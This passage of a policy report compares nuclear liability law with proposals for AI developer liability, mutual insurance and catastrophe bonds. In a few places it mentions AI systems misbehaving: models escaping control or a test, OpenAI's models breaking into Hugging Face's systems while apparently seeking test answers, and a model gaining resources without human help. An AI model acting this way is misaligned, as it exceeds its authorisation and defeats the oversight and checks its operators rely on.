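Reactor owners pay nothing for harm above the cap, so critics call the cap a subsidy. Its yearly value per reactor is the chance that the reactor has an accident exceeding the cap that year, multiplied by the average harm above the cap. For the $100 billion accident, that harm is $83.7 billion. If a reactor has such an accident once in a million years on average, the subsidy is worth about $84,000 per reactor each year, or about $8 million for the 94 operating reactors. If the average is once in 10,000 years, the subsidy is worth about $8.4 million per reactor each year, or almost $800 million in total.

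Nobody has good evidence for choosing between those figures. *Understanding Nuclear Subsidies* (2021), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, which opposes the subsidy, concedes that there is no reliable estimate of the potential damage. Estimates of core damage aren't enough to choose between the figures either, because Three Mile Island's core partly melted, yet the claims were small.

Comparing the cap with unlimited liability also exaggerates how much victims lose. An owner with $10 billion of assets could not pay for a $100 billion accident under any law. Without the Act, its victims would share that $10 billion and whatever insurance the owner had chosen to buy, a total that might well be less than the $16.3 billion they can claim now. In its letter sending the 2021 report to Congress, the NRC defended the Act as a way to resolve claims promptly and fairly, and recommended only modest changes.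 The cap hurts victims most when the company at fault is very rich, and some AI developers are much richer than any utility.

### Capped and exclusive liability for developers

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes applying the nuclear rules to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have". A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the threat involved or the people and infrastructure affected. For these events, the developer would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance, and victims could sue nobody else. The developer could reduce what it owed by showing that the victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it, but not by showing that it had been careful.

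The coverage of near misses is the most original part of the proposal. If a model damages one hospital's computers in a way that could have disabled a thousand, the developer would pay for the one hospital under the same strict rule. It would not pay extra for the larger harm that did not happen, as it would under Weil's proposal. The main benefit of covering near misses is that insurers would handle claims and investigate failures more often than once in a generation.

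Courts would have to decide what "easily" means. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over which AI incidents an insurance scheme should cover, and including near misses would lead to many more. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one lawyer could have argued that the models could easily have done far worse, and another that they were only looking for the answers to a test. Radiation can at least be measured, but American courts have still had to interpret the phrase "nuclear incident".

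Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what companies pay. He would set it well above what a developer could pay, and he suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion, a figure he gives only as a rough example, would make developers do less without making them more careful. A simple case tests this claim. Suppose a company with $400 billion of net assets has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a precaution costing $15 million a year would halve that chance. With no cap, the precaution cuts the company's expected payments by $20 million a year, so the company takes it. With a $200 billion cap, it cuts them by only $10 million, so the company skips it, even though it would cut society's expected losses by $50 million a year.

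Trout would have to show that few precautions of this kind exist, but he offers no evidence of this. Doing less can also be a good result, because a company that faces the full cost of a sufficiently dangerous activity should do less of it. His better argument is that AI's benefits may justify keeping premiums affordable, in which case the cap is a deliberate subsidy and legislators should treat it as one.

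Exclusive liability would also fall on a different party in AI. Price-Anderson channels claims away from the company that built the reactor and toward the one that runs it, while Trout would channel them toward the company that built the model and away from the hospital or bank that uses it. He argues that as models act more independently, their users can do less to prevent accidents and developers can do more. This is persuasive for a model that escapes control, but less so when a company connects a model to a power grid without testing it, because that company made the most important decision yet would owe victims nothing.

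### A mutual owned by developers

Even if liability is capped, insurers may not sell enough cover to pay for it. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, roughly 27 to 45 times the rate for a single-reactor site. He expects the supply to run out somewhere above $500 million. His 2025 article proposes requiring about $2 billion or more of cover, with no exclusions for weapons, critical infrastructure or other catastrophes.

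To produce that much cover, he would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they refused. In such an association, the government makes ordinary insurers pool their money, as insurers did to form ANI. Developers would pay higher premiums than in a mutual because outside investors would expect a profit.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argue for the mutual as a form of governance. They say that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Trout's article adds that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, since few people outside the industry understand the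 newest models.

Kvist and Dattani co-founded AIUC, Trout's employer. In an earlier opinion piece, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, the three offered a much older model, the fire mutual Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual encouraged building in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. Fire spreads from house to house, so neighbors in a wooden city had good reason to care how others built.

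A small example shows why a mutual might set strict standards. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $2 billion loss, and they split every loss equally. Each would pay an average of $20 million a year. A developer can halve its risk by spending $5 million a year on a precaution, which saves the group an average of $10 million a year. But a developer that adopts the precaution alone gets only a fifth of that saving, or $2 million, so it skips the precaution. If the mutual requires everyone to adopt it, each member spends $5 million and saves $10 million, so all five should vote for the rule.

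The mutual would also be cheaper than outside insurance. To have $2 billion ready, each member would commit $400 million, which would cost it $20 million a year if capital costs 5%. Including its share of expected losses, each member would pay about $40 million a year before expenses. At a rate of 8%, outside insurance for the same $2 billion would cost $160 million a year, and insurers might not sell it.

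The savings depend on members not having accidents at the same time. If one method of getting past safeguards worked on two developers' models in the same year, the mutual could owe $4 billion. Members also have little financial reason to vote for precautions against losses far above $2 billion, except to protect their own remaining assets.

NEIL is an imperfect precedent for an AI mutual because it mainly insures the utilities' own property, while a stock insurer, ANI, covers harm to the public. Utilities would want to keep their reactors intact even if nobody could sue them. An AI disaster might not damage the developer's own equipment, so members of an AI mutual might lack this incentive to prevent one. The second layer of Price-Anderson is a closer parallel because plant owners insure one another against claims from the public.

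### Making rivals pay what a bankrupt company cannot

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) keeps the basic idea of that second layer but removes the cap. If a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of the damage, the other frontier developers would owe the rest. Friedman takes the design from the state associations that use money from surviving insurers to pay the policyholders of failed ones.

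Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets causes a $200 billion disaster. It pays $50 billion, and its four rivals owe the remaining $150 billion. Each rival's share depends on its risk, which a formula would estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. If the shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the rivals would owe $60 billion, $45 billion, $30 billion and $15 billion. A rival that owed $15 billion but had only $10 billion would go bankrupt too.

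This gives each company a large stake in the others' conduct. If the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, its expected cost to the rival with the 20% share is $30 million a year. That rival would gain by spending up to $15 million a year to halve the chance. Friedman expects developers to agree on audits, form mutuals and share tools for detecting dangerous behavior in models.

Pooling liability could create moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay for the harm. Friedman's main answer is that rivals pay only after the company at fault has spent everything it has. That makes his scheme harsher on a careless company than Price-Anderson, which makes the other owners contribute after the first $500 million. He admits that bankruptcy could backfire if it destroyed a company doing valuable safety work or sent its staff to a less careful competitor.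 In that case, the law could set a lower threshold for the rivals' payments and treat them as loans. The industry, instead of the victims, would pay for any remaining carelessness, and Friedman thinks this would make rivals watch one another more closely.

Friedman's formula is weaker than his answer on moral hazard because it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a developer's size rather than its care. Two companies that matched on all three would owe the same share even if one tested its models for six months and the other for a week. The federal deposit insurer, which he cites as an example, also sets banks' payments by formula, but it has decades of bank failures to check its formulas against.

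The other big difference from nuclear power is that Friedman's plan doesn't cap what a company could owe for a rival's accident. Another company's accident can cost a reactor owner at most $166 million per reactor, but a careful AI developer could lose everything because of a company it had no power to stop. A cap on each rival's share would make the plan less frightening to investors but leave more victims uncompensated. Friedman also points out that his plan does nothing unless courts first hold the original developer liable.

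### How far developers resemble reactor owners

Kierans and colleagues consider civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI for liability law, because in both cases one failure could do more harm than ordinary compensation can cover. They distinguish this parallel from the weaker comparison with nuclear weapons, and concede that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe are less clear for AI than for nuclear power.

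Each reactor carries about 1% of the nuclear pool, whereas each developer in a five-member AI pool would carry 20%. Developers would therefore have far more reason to monitor one another, but they would be far less able to absorb a loss. Matching the nuclear pool's $15.8 billion would require more than $3 billion from each developer, and if one left the business, the pool would lose a fifth of its money.

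Reactors also change slowly, so an inspector can apply lessons from one plant to dozens of similar plants, and ANI can expect to recover a large loss from many years of future premiums. AI developers replace their models within months and keep their methods secret. Most utilities do not compete for the same customers, so a utility loses little by explaining how a pump failed, whereas a developer that explains how its model escaped a test may reveal the model's capabilities to competitors.

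Friedman replies that competitors can cooperate, citing large US law firms that formed mutuals to insure themselves against malpractice claims even though they compete for clients and could buy commercial insurance. The example shows that rivalry alone does not prevent firms from forming a mutual. But a law firm can describe a missed deadline without revealing anything its rivals want to copy, which may not be true of an AI developer describing its own failures.

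#### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids many agreements among competitors. Courts judge most safety collaborations under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. Friedman thinks genuine collaboration on safety would pass, and he suggests an explicit exemption in the statute to remove doubt.

He is probably right about sharing incident reports or agreeing on a common test. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because, whatever the members' motives, it would protect their existing products from competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, so developers could not count on a safety defense. But a broad exemption would remove an important check on collusion. A narrower one could protect shared incident reports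 and testing standards while requiring a government agency to approve any agreement that affects prices or release dates.

#### New and foreign developers

Legislators could require a mutual to accept any developer that meets published standards, or let developers it shuts out buy cover from a joint underwriting association. Price is also a barrier for newcomers. A developer with $600 million of revenue would spend more than a quarter of it on $2 billion of outside cover priced at $160 million. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover if they limited their activities.

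Foreign developers are harder to include. A reactor stays in the country that licensed it, but a company can train a model abroad and serve Americans over the internet. US law could require insurance from a foreign company with American customers and assets, but the requirement would be hard to enforce against a company with neither. Friedman's plan would then either leave that company's victims uncompensated or charge American companies for harm caused by a rival they could not inspect. Countries with nuclear power have a treaty on shared compensation, but it adds only about $57 million for an accident in the United States.

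#### Open-weight models

A nuclear operator can shut down a faulty reactor, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. A mutual that insured the release might face claims for years from versions of the model it had never seen. It would probably refuse to cover the most capable open models or charge high premiums for them.

That might be sensible caution, but most members would also sell access to closed models and would profit if a free competitor disappeared. Under Friedman's formula, by contrast, a dangerous open release could carry too small a share of the industry's liability, because a company that gives its model away earns little revenue from it. A regulator could correct both problems by setting the terms for open models itself.

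### Whether members would police or protect one another

INPO helped remove two executives, which shows that an industry body can be strict when competitors' money and reputations are at stake. Weil's objection to paid verifiers applies less to a mutual whose members would each lose $400 million in a serious accident. But those members would also benefit from keeping an embarrassing incident quiet, and INPO's ratings are usually private. Keeping ratings private encourages plant managers to be frank with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing when the inspectors are lenient.

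Trout warns that a monopoly insurer might keep industry standards low and help all its policyholders meet them. Courts judge negligence partly by those standards, so raising them would make the policyholders easier to sue. Under strict liability, meeting a low standard would not protect a developer from a claim, and the insurer could save money only by preventing harm. A developers' mutual without strict liability could therefore be worse than no mutual.

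Critics also doubt that any insurer could assess the risks of such new technology. Trout agrees that this would be difficult, but notes that a government agency would have the same problem. An insurer that could not rank developers by risk could still refuse to cover any that lacked a particular safeguard, and it could charge more for larger operations, which would at least discourage the riskiest expansion. Another objection is that insurers would lobby to weaken liability. Trout responds by citing a study that found surprisingly little sign that insurers influenced US tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s.

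He takes more seriously the possibility that a successful mutual would leave the government without its own expertise. He replies that private regulation often works better when companies expect the government to step in if it fails. The nuclear record supports him. Reactor operators took INPO's warnings seriously partly because the NRC also received them, and the NRC can order a reactor to shut down. No US agency has comparable authority over frontier models. A mutual that found a member's model dangerous could cancel the member's insurance, but this would force the member to stop only if the law required insurance to operate.

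## How cyber and pandemic catastrophe bonds are priced

A developers' mutual can pay only what its members can afford. Insurers can raise more money to cover rare disasters by selling catastrophe bonds to pension funds and other outside investors, who lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Most of these bonds cover hurricanes and earthquakes. The World Bank sold bonds for pandemics in 2017, and insurers have sold them for cyber disasters since 2023. In both cases, investors had few past losses on which to base a price.

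### From issue to maturity

The largest cyber bond so far is PoleStar Re 2026-1, which the London insurer Beazley arranged in December 2025. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), an entry in a trade publication's directory of catastrophe bonds, gives its terms. PoleStar Re, a special purpose insurer in Bermuda, provides Beazley with $300 million of reinsurance against a single very large cyber event. It sold the same amount of bonds to investors and uses the money as collateral.

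The collateral normally goes into very safe assets. The insurer Axis arranged the first public cyber bond in 2023, and its collateral went into a US Treasury money market fund (Insurance Journal, 2023). Investors receive what the fund earns plus a spread, which is the sponsor's premium for the cover. Axis's spread was 9.75% a year, so if the fund earned 4%, an investor with $1 million in the bond would receive $137,500 a year.

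If no covered event happens before the bond matures, investors get their money back. PoleStar Re redeemed Beazley's first public cyber bond this way on January 7, 2026, according to the Bermuda Stock Exchange's *Delisting of PoleStar Re Ltd Series 2024-1 Class A* (2026). If a covered event does happen, the special company pays the sponsor out of the collateral, and investors lose that part of their money. The sponsor does not have to worry about whether investors can pay, because they have already put up the money. The drawback is that $300 million must sit in safe assets for three years to back a payment that will probably never be made.

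Insurers sell most of these bonds under Rule 144A, a US securities rule that lets large institutions resell them to one another, as *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital* explains. An investor who becomes nervous can therefore try to sell early, but this is difficult with cyber bonds because few investors trade them.

### Three kinds of trigger

The trigger is the event or measurement that releases the money. Beazley's bond uses an indemnity trigger, which depends on the sponsor's own losses. Its middle class of notes starts to lose money when one cyber event costs Beazley more than $600 million, and loses everything at $1 billion.

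The payout on Swiss Re's 2023 cyber bond depended on losses across the whole insurance industry, which a company called PERILS estimates. Artemis reports that the bond was set to start paying when those losses reached $9 billion and to pay in full at $11.5 billion. Hannover Re's Cumulus Re bond uses a parametric trigger, which is based on a physical measurement. According to Artemis, it pays if certain cloud services in certain US regions stop for longer than a set period, reportedly 24 hours. Amazon's cloud service has since had a major outage, but it did not last that long.

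The three triggers can give very different results for the same event. The table applies them to two invented ones.

| Event | Beazley's middle class | Swiss Re's industry trigger | Cloud outage trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack costs insurers $8 billion, including $900 million for Beazley, with no cloud outage | Investors lose 75% | No loss | No loss |
| A 36-hour cloud outage costs insurers $10 billion, including $400 million for Beazley | No loss | Investors lose 40% | Bond pays |

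An indemnity trigger matches the payment to the sponsor's losses, but it exposes investors to moral hazard, because the sponsor chooses its customers and settles their claims, and may do both less carefully once investors bear part of the cost. An industry or physical trigger largely removes this moral hazard but creates basis risk, meaning that the sponsor may suffer a large loss and receive nothing. A physical trigger also pays sooner, because measuring an outage takes hours, while adding up insurance claims can take years.

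In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed computers around the world, an early test for cyber catastrophe bonds. Artemis thought the cloud outage bond was the least likely to be affected, while the outlook for the others depended on how insurers' claims developed.

Sponsors mostly get the trigger they prefer, an indemnity trigger, which is based on their own losses. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) lists ten cyber deals from January 2023 to September 2024. Seven used indemnity triggers, two used industry losses and one used a physical measurement. The wider market was similar in the second quarter of 2026, when indemnity triggers accounted for 81% of the catastrophe bonds issued, industry losses for 15% and physical measurements for 3%, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

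### The price of Beazley's bond

Beazley divided its bond into three classes, each covering a share of a different range of losses. The loss probabilities came from a model by the firm RMS. The expected loss is the share of their money that investors can expect to lose each year, on average, and the spread multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
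| Size | $140 million | $100 million | $60 million |
| Range of Beazley's losses covered | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | $600 million to $1 billion | $500 million to $600 million |
| Yearly chance of any loss to investors | 0.98% | 1.81% | 2.33% |
| Expected loss | 0.82% | 1.31% | 2.05% |
| Spread | 7% | 9% | 10.5% |
| Spread multiple | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

If one attack cost Beazley $800 million, Class C would lose all $60 million. Class B would lose half its money, or $50 million, because $800 million is halfway through its range. Class A would lose nothing, so Beazley would collect $110 million.

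Beazley pays about $25 million a year for the three classes together, while the modeled average payout is about $3.7 million a year. Investors charge the remaining $21 million or so for putting their money at risk. In the simple example of a single $1 billion policy, a 5% charge for capital raised the premium to about six times the expected loss. Beazley's bond has almost the same structure, and its total premium is 6.8 times the expected loss.

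Class A, the safest class, has the highest multiple because investors want a minimum return for tying up their money even when a loss is very unlikely, and dividing that return by a tiny expected loss produces a large multiple. Class A investors still earn less above their expected loss than Class C investors do, at 6.2 percentage points compared with 8.5.

The probabilities also imply that cyber losses have a fat tail. In the model, a loss of at least $1 billion is 42% as likely as one of at least $500 million, which corresponds to a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.25. Investors can accept such a fat tail because, like an insurer with a policy limit, they can lose only a fixed amount.

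### What the multiple pays for, and why it fell

A multiple of 8.5 means the true expected loss could be 8.5 times the model's figure before Class A investors lost money on average. Investors want that margin because cyber models are new and there has been no cyber catastrophe to check them against. They also want to be paid for holding a bond that is hard to sell, and for the chance that a huge cyberattack would also hurt their other investments.

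Beazley used to pay much more. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded* puts the average multiple at 10.7 for Beazley's 2024 bonds and 6.8 for the 2026-1 classes, a fall of 36%. This is partly because the newer classes are riskier on average, and riskier bonds tend to have lower multiples. But the fall is also large between bonds of similar risk. Artemis reports that Beazley marketed a 2024 bond with an expected loss of 1.26% at a spread of 12% to 13%, a multiple of about 10. Class B has almost the same expected loss and pays 9%.

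Gallagher Securities says that the "innovation premium" on cyber bonds has disappeared, but it structured Beazley's bond and would like to sell more, so it has an incentive to say this. According to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, the rating agency AM Best thinks some of the premium remains, and that prices may have fallen partly because Beazley and Chubb, the other regular sponsor, were open with investors about their policies and models.

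Investors also had a lot of money to put into catastrophe bonds of any kind. The average multiple across the whole market fell from 4.8 in the second quarter of 2023 to 3.1 two years later and 2.3 in the second quarter of 2026. Demand for Beazley's bond was strong enough that it sold $300 million of notes against an initial target of $200 million, and the final spread on Class C was below the range first offered, according to Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far*. Growing confidence in cyber models does not explain the whole fall in the cost of cyber bonds, because hurricane bonds also became cheaper for sponsors.

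Cyber bonds still cost sponsors more than other bonds. Comparing their multiples with the market average of 2.3 exaggerates the difference, because the average bond has a higher expected loss, and bonds with very low expected losses can have high multiples. A few of these had multiples above 10 in 2026. But Artemis finds that cyber multiples are meaningfully higher than those of property bonds with similar expected losses.

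### A small part of a large market

In late November 2026, investors held $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds and similar securities, including $22 billion issued that year, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. AM Best counted $1.235 billion of public cyber bonds at the end of 2025, about 2% of the market at the time. Four of those bonds, worth $415 million in total, had two-year terms that began around the start of 2024. If all four ended on schedule, about $820 million of the cyber bonds AM Best counted remained in November 2026, or 1.2% of the market by then. Beazley had sponsored $670 million of that remainder.

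By comparison, Pain cites a rough estimate that the world's cyber policies could pay out a total of $400 billion to $450 billion. The bonds are useful to two or three insurers but do not yet cover much of the world's cyber risk.

### Claude Mythos and the attacks of late 2026

Beazley's 2026-1 bond runs until the end of 2028. Investors agreed on its price before Claude Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic restricted access to in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. Either development could make the risk model used to price the bond out of date.

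Man Group, an investment manager, argued in July that existing cyber bonds should be fairly well protected (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). Most of them pay out only if a single event causes an enormous loss. If AI helped criminals carry out 10,000 separate attacks that each cost Beazley $100,000, Beazley would lose $1 billion, but its bond investors would lose nothing.

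This argument is persuasive for the kind of attack reported so far, which the British agency described as faster and cheaper but not new. It is less persuasive for Chubb's $150 million bond from 2025, which adds up losses over a year. It also doesn't apply if AI makes a single attack on thousands of companies more likely. The parties to a bond could also dispute what counts as one event if many criminals used the same AI tool to exploit the same flaw in the same week.

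If spreads stayed the same and AI doubled the expected loss of every class, the multiples would fall to between 2.6 and 4.3, still above the market average. If AI raised expected losses fivefold, Class C investors would barely break even on average.

Modelers have not yet said how large AI's effect on cyber risk is. In Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026), Brittany Baker of the modeling firm CyberCube called AI an "amplifier" of cyber threats and said it could make attacks more frequent or more severe and create new points of failure shared by many companies. CyberCube does not plan to release its next catastrophe model until mid-2027.

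Nobody sold a public cyber bond in the first ten months of 2026. Baker attributes this to a lack of supply rather than to fear of Mythos. Ordinary reinsurance had become cheap, so insurers had little need for bonds, and investors wanted to buy more of them than sponsors wanted to sell.

In November a Microsoft 365 outage cost insurers between $100 million and $1 billion, a tenfold range that shows how hard it is to estimate a cyber loss even after it has happened. Euler ILS, an investment firm, expected no cyber bond to come close to paying (Willard, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*). Swiss Re's bond would have started to pay at $9 billion, nine times the top of the range.

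A week later Beazley began marketing a fifth public bond, with a target of $200 million or more (Evans 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). Its spread will be the first good evidence of how much investors think AI has changed the risk. Until then, the claim that the market has reacted calmly to Mythos depends mostly on statements by firms that buy, sell or model these bonds.

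### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank designed its pandemic bonds after the 2014 to 2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when international money arrived late. It sold $320 million of them in June 2017 and added $105 million of cover through swaps, which are contracts that work in much the same way. The payouts were meant for the world's poorest countries, and Japan and Germany helped pay for the cover.

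The larger class, of $225 million, mainly covered pandemic flu and paid a spread of 6.5%. The smaller class, of $95 million, covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases and paid 11.1%. Together, the spreads cost about $25 million a year, or $75 million over the three-year term.

The trigger was a physical measurement based on official counts of cases and deaths. For a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

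- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- at least 250 people had died
- at least 20 people had died in a second country
- the number of cases was still growing

Covid-19 had killed 250 people by early February 2020 and at least 20 in a second country by the end of that month. But the 12 weeks, counted from China's first report to the World Health Organization on December 31, did not end until late March. Cases in the eligible countries were then not growing fast enough, according to a first calculation. In April, the modeling firm AIR Worldwide confirmed that the outbreak had met every condition as of March 31, when the official death toll was above 35,000.

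Investors in the smaller class lost all $95 million. Those in the larger class lost $37.5 million, a sixth of their money, because that was the most they could lose from a coronavirus outbreak. Including the swaps, the payout was about $196 million, which the World Bank divided among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

#### What the critics got right

The criticism had begun before Covid. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020. The bonds paid nothing because too few people died in a second country, although a separate cash fund sent some help. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the facility waited for too many deaths before it paid, and that donors would do better to spend the money on detecting and stopping outbreaks early.

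Some critics also said that the bonds enriched investors at the expense of the poor, which looked true in 2019, but bondholders eventually lost $132.5 million and received about $75 million in spreads. Only investors in the larger class made a profit, collecting about $44 million and losing $37.5 million.

Jonas's complaint about delay is much stronger. Money for tests and protective equipment does the most good in the first weeks of an outbreak, when the trigger prevented payment. The World Bank could have chosen a looser trigger, but investors would have charged more for it. If a looser trigger had raised the expected loss by three percentage points a year, then at a multiple of 2, the spread on $320 million of bonds would have risen by six points, or about $19 million a year.

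The World Bank dropped its plans for a second set of pandemic bonds in 2020 and closed the facility in 2021. Its Pandemic Fund, set up in 2022, gives countries grants to prepare for outbreaks, which is closer to what Jonas had wanted.

### What investors need before they will price a new danger

Investors bought both kinds of bond without a long record of losses, but they did need a model. Man Group considers the arrival of cyber models and industry loss indices a key factor in making cyber bonds possible. A model does not have to be very accurate, because investors who distrust it can demand a high multiple of the expected loss it produces. Without a model, the sponsor and investors have no common figure to bargain over, and nobody can tell whether a 9% spread is generous.

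The contract also has to define the disaster so that both sides will agree on whether it has happened. Pain found that cyber bonds differ in the events and periods they cover and in how they exclude war and failures of critical infrastructure. The pandemic bonds, which had a precise definition, show that precision is not enough. It gives investors the clear trigger they care about but doesn't ensure that the money arrives when a health minister needs it.

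The third requirement is that the disaster should not do too much damage to investors' other holdings. Catastrophe bonds became popular largely because a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market. But during the Covid pandemic, US share prices fell by about a third between February 19 and March 23, 2020, just before investors lost money on the pandemic bonds. Losing money is worse for investors when their other holdings have also fallen. If they valued a dollar twice as highly in those conditions, an expected loss of 0.82% would be as bad for them as one of 1.64% from a disaster that didn't affect markets, and they would want a higher spread.

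A severe cyberattack could have a similar effect on share prices, which made the investors Pain spoke to cautious. They can tolerate the link while cyber bonds are about 1% of the market. One interviewee thought funds might in principle put 5% to 10% of their money, or $5 billion to $10 billion, into cyber. CyberCube has estimated that insurers will need $121 billion of capital to withstand the kind of US cyber loss expected once in 250 years. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that a September 2026 study by the Swiss Re Institute concluded that the most extreme cyber losses exceed what the private sector can carry.

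## Proposed catastrophe bonds for frontier AI

Two groups of researchers have proposed extending catastrophe bonds to AI. No such bond appears to have reached the market by early December 2026, so both proposals have to be judged on their arithmetic and on how similar bonds have sold.

### Developers as sponsors

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, proposes that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds themselves, as the insurer Beazley does for cyberattacks. If an AI disaster met the bond's definition, investors' money would go to compensation. Daniel Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk, and Gabriel Weil is the law professor who proposed punitive damages for near misses.

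Developers might not buy bond cover voluntarily. Reti and Weil think some would want it even before courts have settled what developers owe. But Weil and Arnold told California's panel that insurance probably won't work without liability, and the same reasoning applies to bonds. Reti and Weil therefore suggest that regulators could require a minimum amount of bond cover for a license, similar to the requirements for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. The new state laws do not require official approval before a release, so legislators would also have to create the license.

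### A payment tied to a safety index

To limit moral hazard, Reti and Weil would charge each developer a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices. The index would draw on the work of groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities. Developers would have to publish risk measurements and accept outside audits.

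Suppose a developer has $100 million of cover and pays 10% of that a year with the best score or 14% with the worst. Improving from the worst score to the best would save it $4 million a year. Reti and Weil say frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so $4 million is unlikely to change their behavior much. With $5 billion of cover, the same improvement would save $200 million a year. The index could be a real incentive, but only if the bonds were far larger than the first ones would be.

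The January article compares the index to credit ratings. Six months later, Weil cited the credit rating agencies of 2008 as a warning about verifiers that depend on fees from the companies they check. An index run by an industry consortium, one of the article's options, could have the same weakness. Bond investors might not catch the problem even with their own money at stake, since people who trusted the ratings before 2008 also had money at stake.

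Reti has a business interest in the proposal as co-founder and chief executive of Exona Lab. According to ITC Europe's *The Challenge*, a page about a startup competition that Exona won in May 2026, the company's software helps insurers, reinsurers and brokers measure their exposure to AI liability. A market for AI catastrophe bonds would increase demand for such software. This interest is a reason to check the proposal's numbers, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

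### What would release the money

One of the three triggers Reti and Weil consider is a court award, which would match the payment to the harm but could take many years. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended 24 years after the accident. Catastrophe bonds usually last only a few years, so investors' money could be tied up long after the bond was due to end.

A trigger based on a measured event would pay much faster. The proposal's example is a model that gains access to resources above some limit without human help. Such a trigger can pay when little harm has occurred. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 without taking customer data, yet a trigger based on unauthorized access might have cost investors their entire investment. The same trigger would pay nothing if terrorists killed thousands of people with a virus they had designed with a chatbot's help, because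 the model would not have gained access to anything.

The remaining option is to have the bonds pay out when AI losses across the whole industry exceed a set total. Nobody would have to prove whose model was at fault, but investors in a careful developer's bond could lose their money because of a careless rival, so they would charge the careful developer for that risk. Reti and Weil acknowledge that this weakens the incentive to be safe and hope the index would restore some of it.

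Someone would also have to decide which losses AI had caused. One reader of AI Frontiers asked what would happen if an AI held money in the name of a human accomplice, or if models from several developers worked together. The article does not answer these questions. It suggests combining triggers, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court ruling on liability would release it. Escrow would secure the money, but victims would still have to wait for the court's ruling.

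### What $50 million a year would buy

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6. They calculate the developer's yearly payment as

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

A payment of 10% to 14% is 5 to 7 times the expected loss of 2%, so the spread multiple is 5 to 7, not 4 to 6. The paper's multiples look lower because it adds the expected loss separately, after multiplying. This affects the comparison with the range of 2 to 5 that the paper takes from past catastrophe bonds. A spread multiple of 4 to 6 would mean a payment of 8% to 12%.

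The higher figures are still plausible for a new kind of bond. The riskiest class of Beazley's 2026-1 bond pays 10.5% for a similar expected loss. But those investors had a cyber risk model, and investors in an AI bond would probably want a higher return.

Reti and Weil suppose that five developers each pay $10 million a year. If annual payments are 10% to 14% of the cover, the combined $50 million supports $357 million to $500 million of cover, which they round to $350 million to $500 million. The average payout would be only $7 million to $10 million a year. If each developer had its own bond, as basing its payment on its own score suggests, each would have only $71 million to $100 million of cover. OpenAI reportedly already had up to $300 million of insurance in 2025.

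State laws treat property damage as catastrophic once it exceeds $1 billion, so the full $500 million would cover less than half of any such loss. At $12 million per death, $500 million corresponds to about 42 deaths.

The assumed 2% may also be too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, forecasts of an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage averaged 4% or 5% a year through 2050. If such a disaster cost investors all their principal and the multiples stayed at 5 to 7, investors would want 20% to 35% a year, and $50 million would buy only $143 million to $250 million of cover. The survey is an imperfect guide because it covers AI from any developer and its forecasters may expect most of the danger to come later.

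Reti and Weil call their estimate a minimum and think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Developers would then pay $300 million to $700 million a year at their prices. A $5 billion market would equal about 7% of the money now in catastrophe bonds and similar securities, but it would cover less than 3% of a $180 billion disaster.

### Bonds for the AI systems of today

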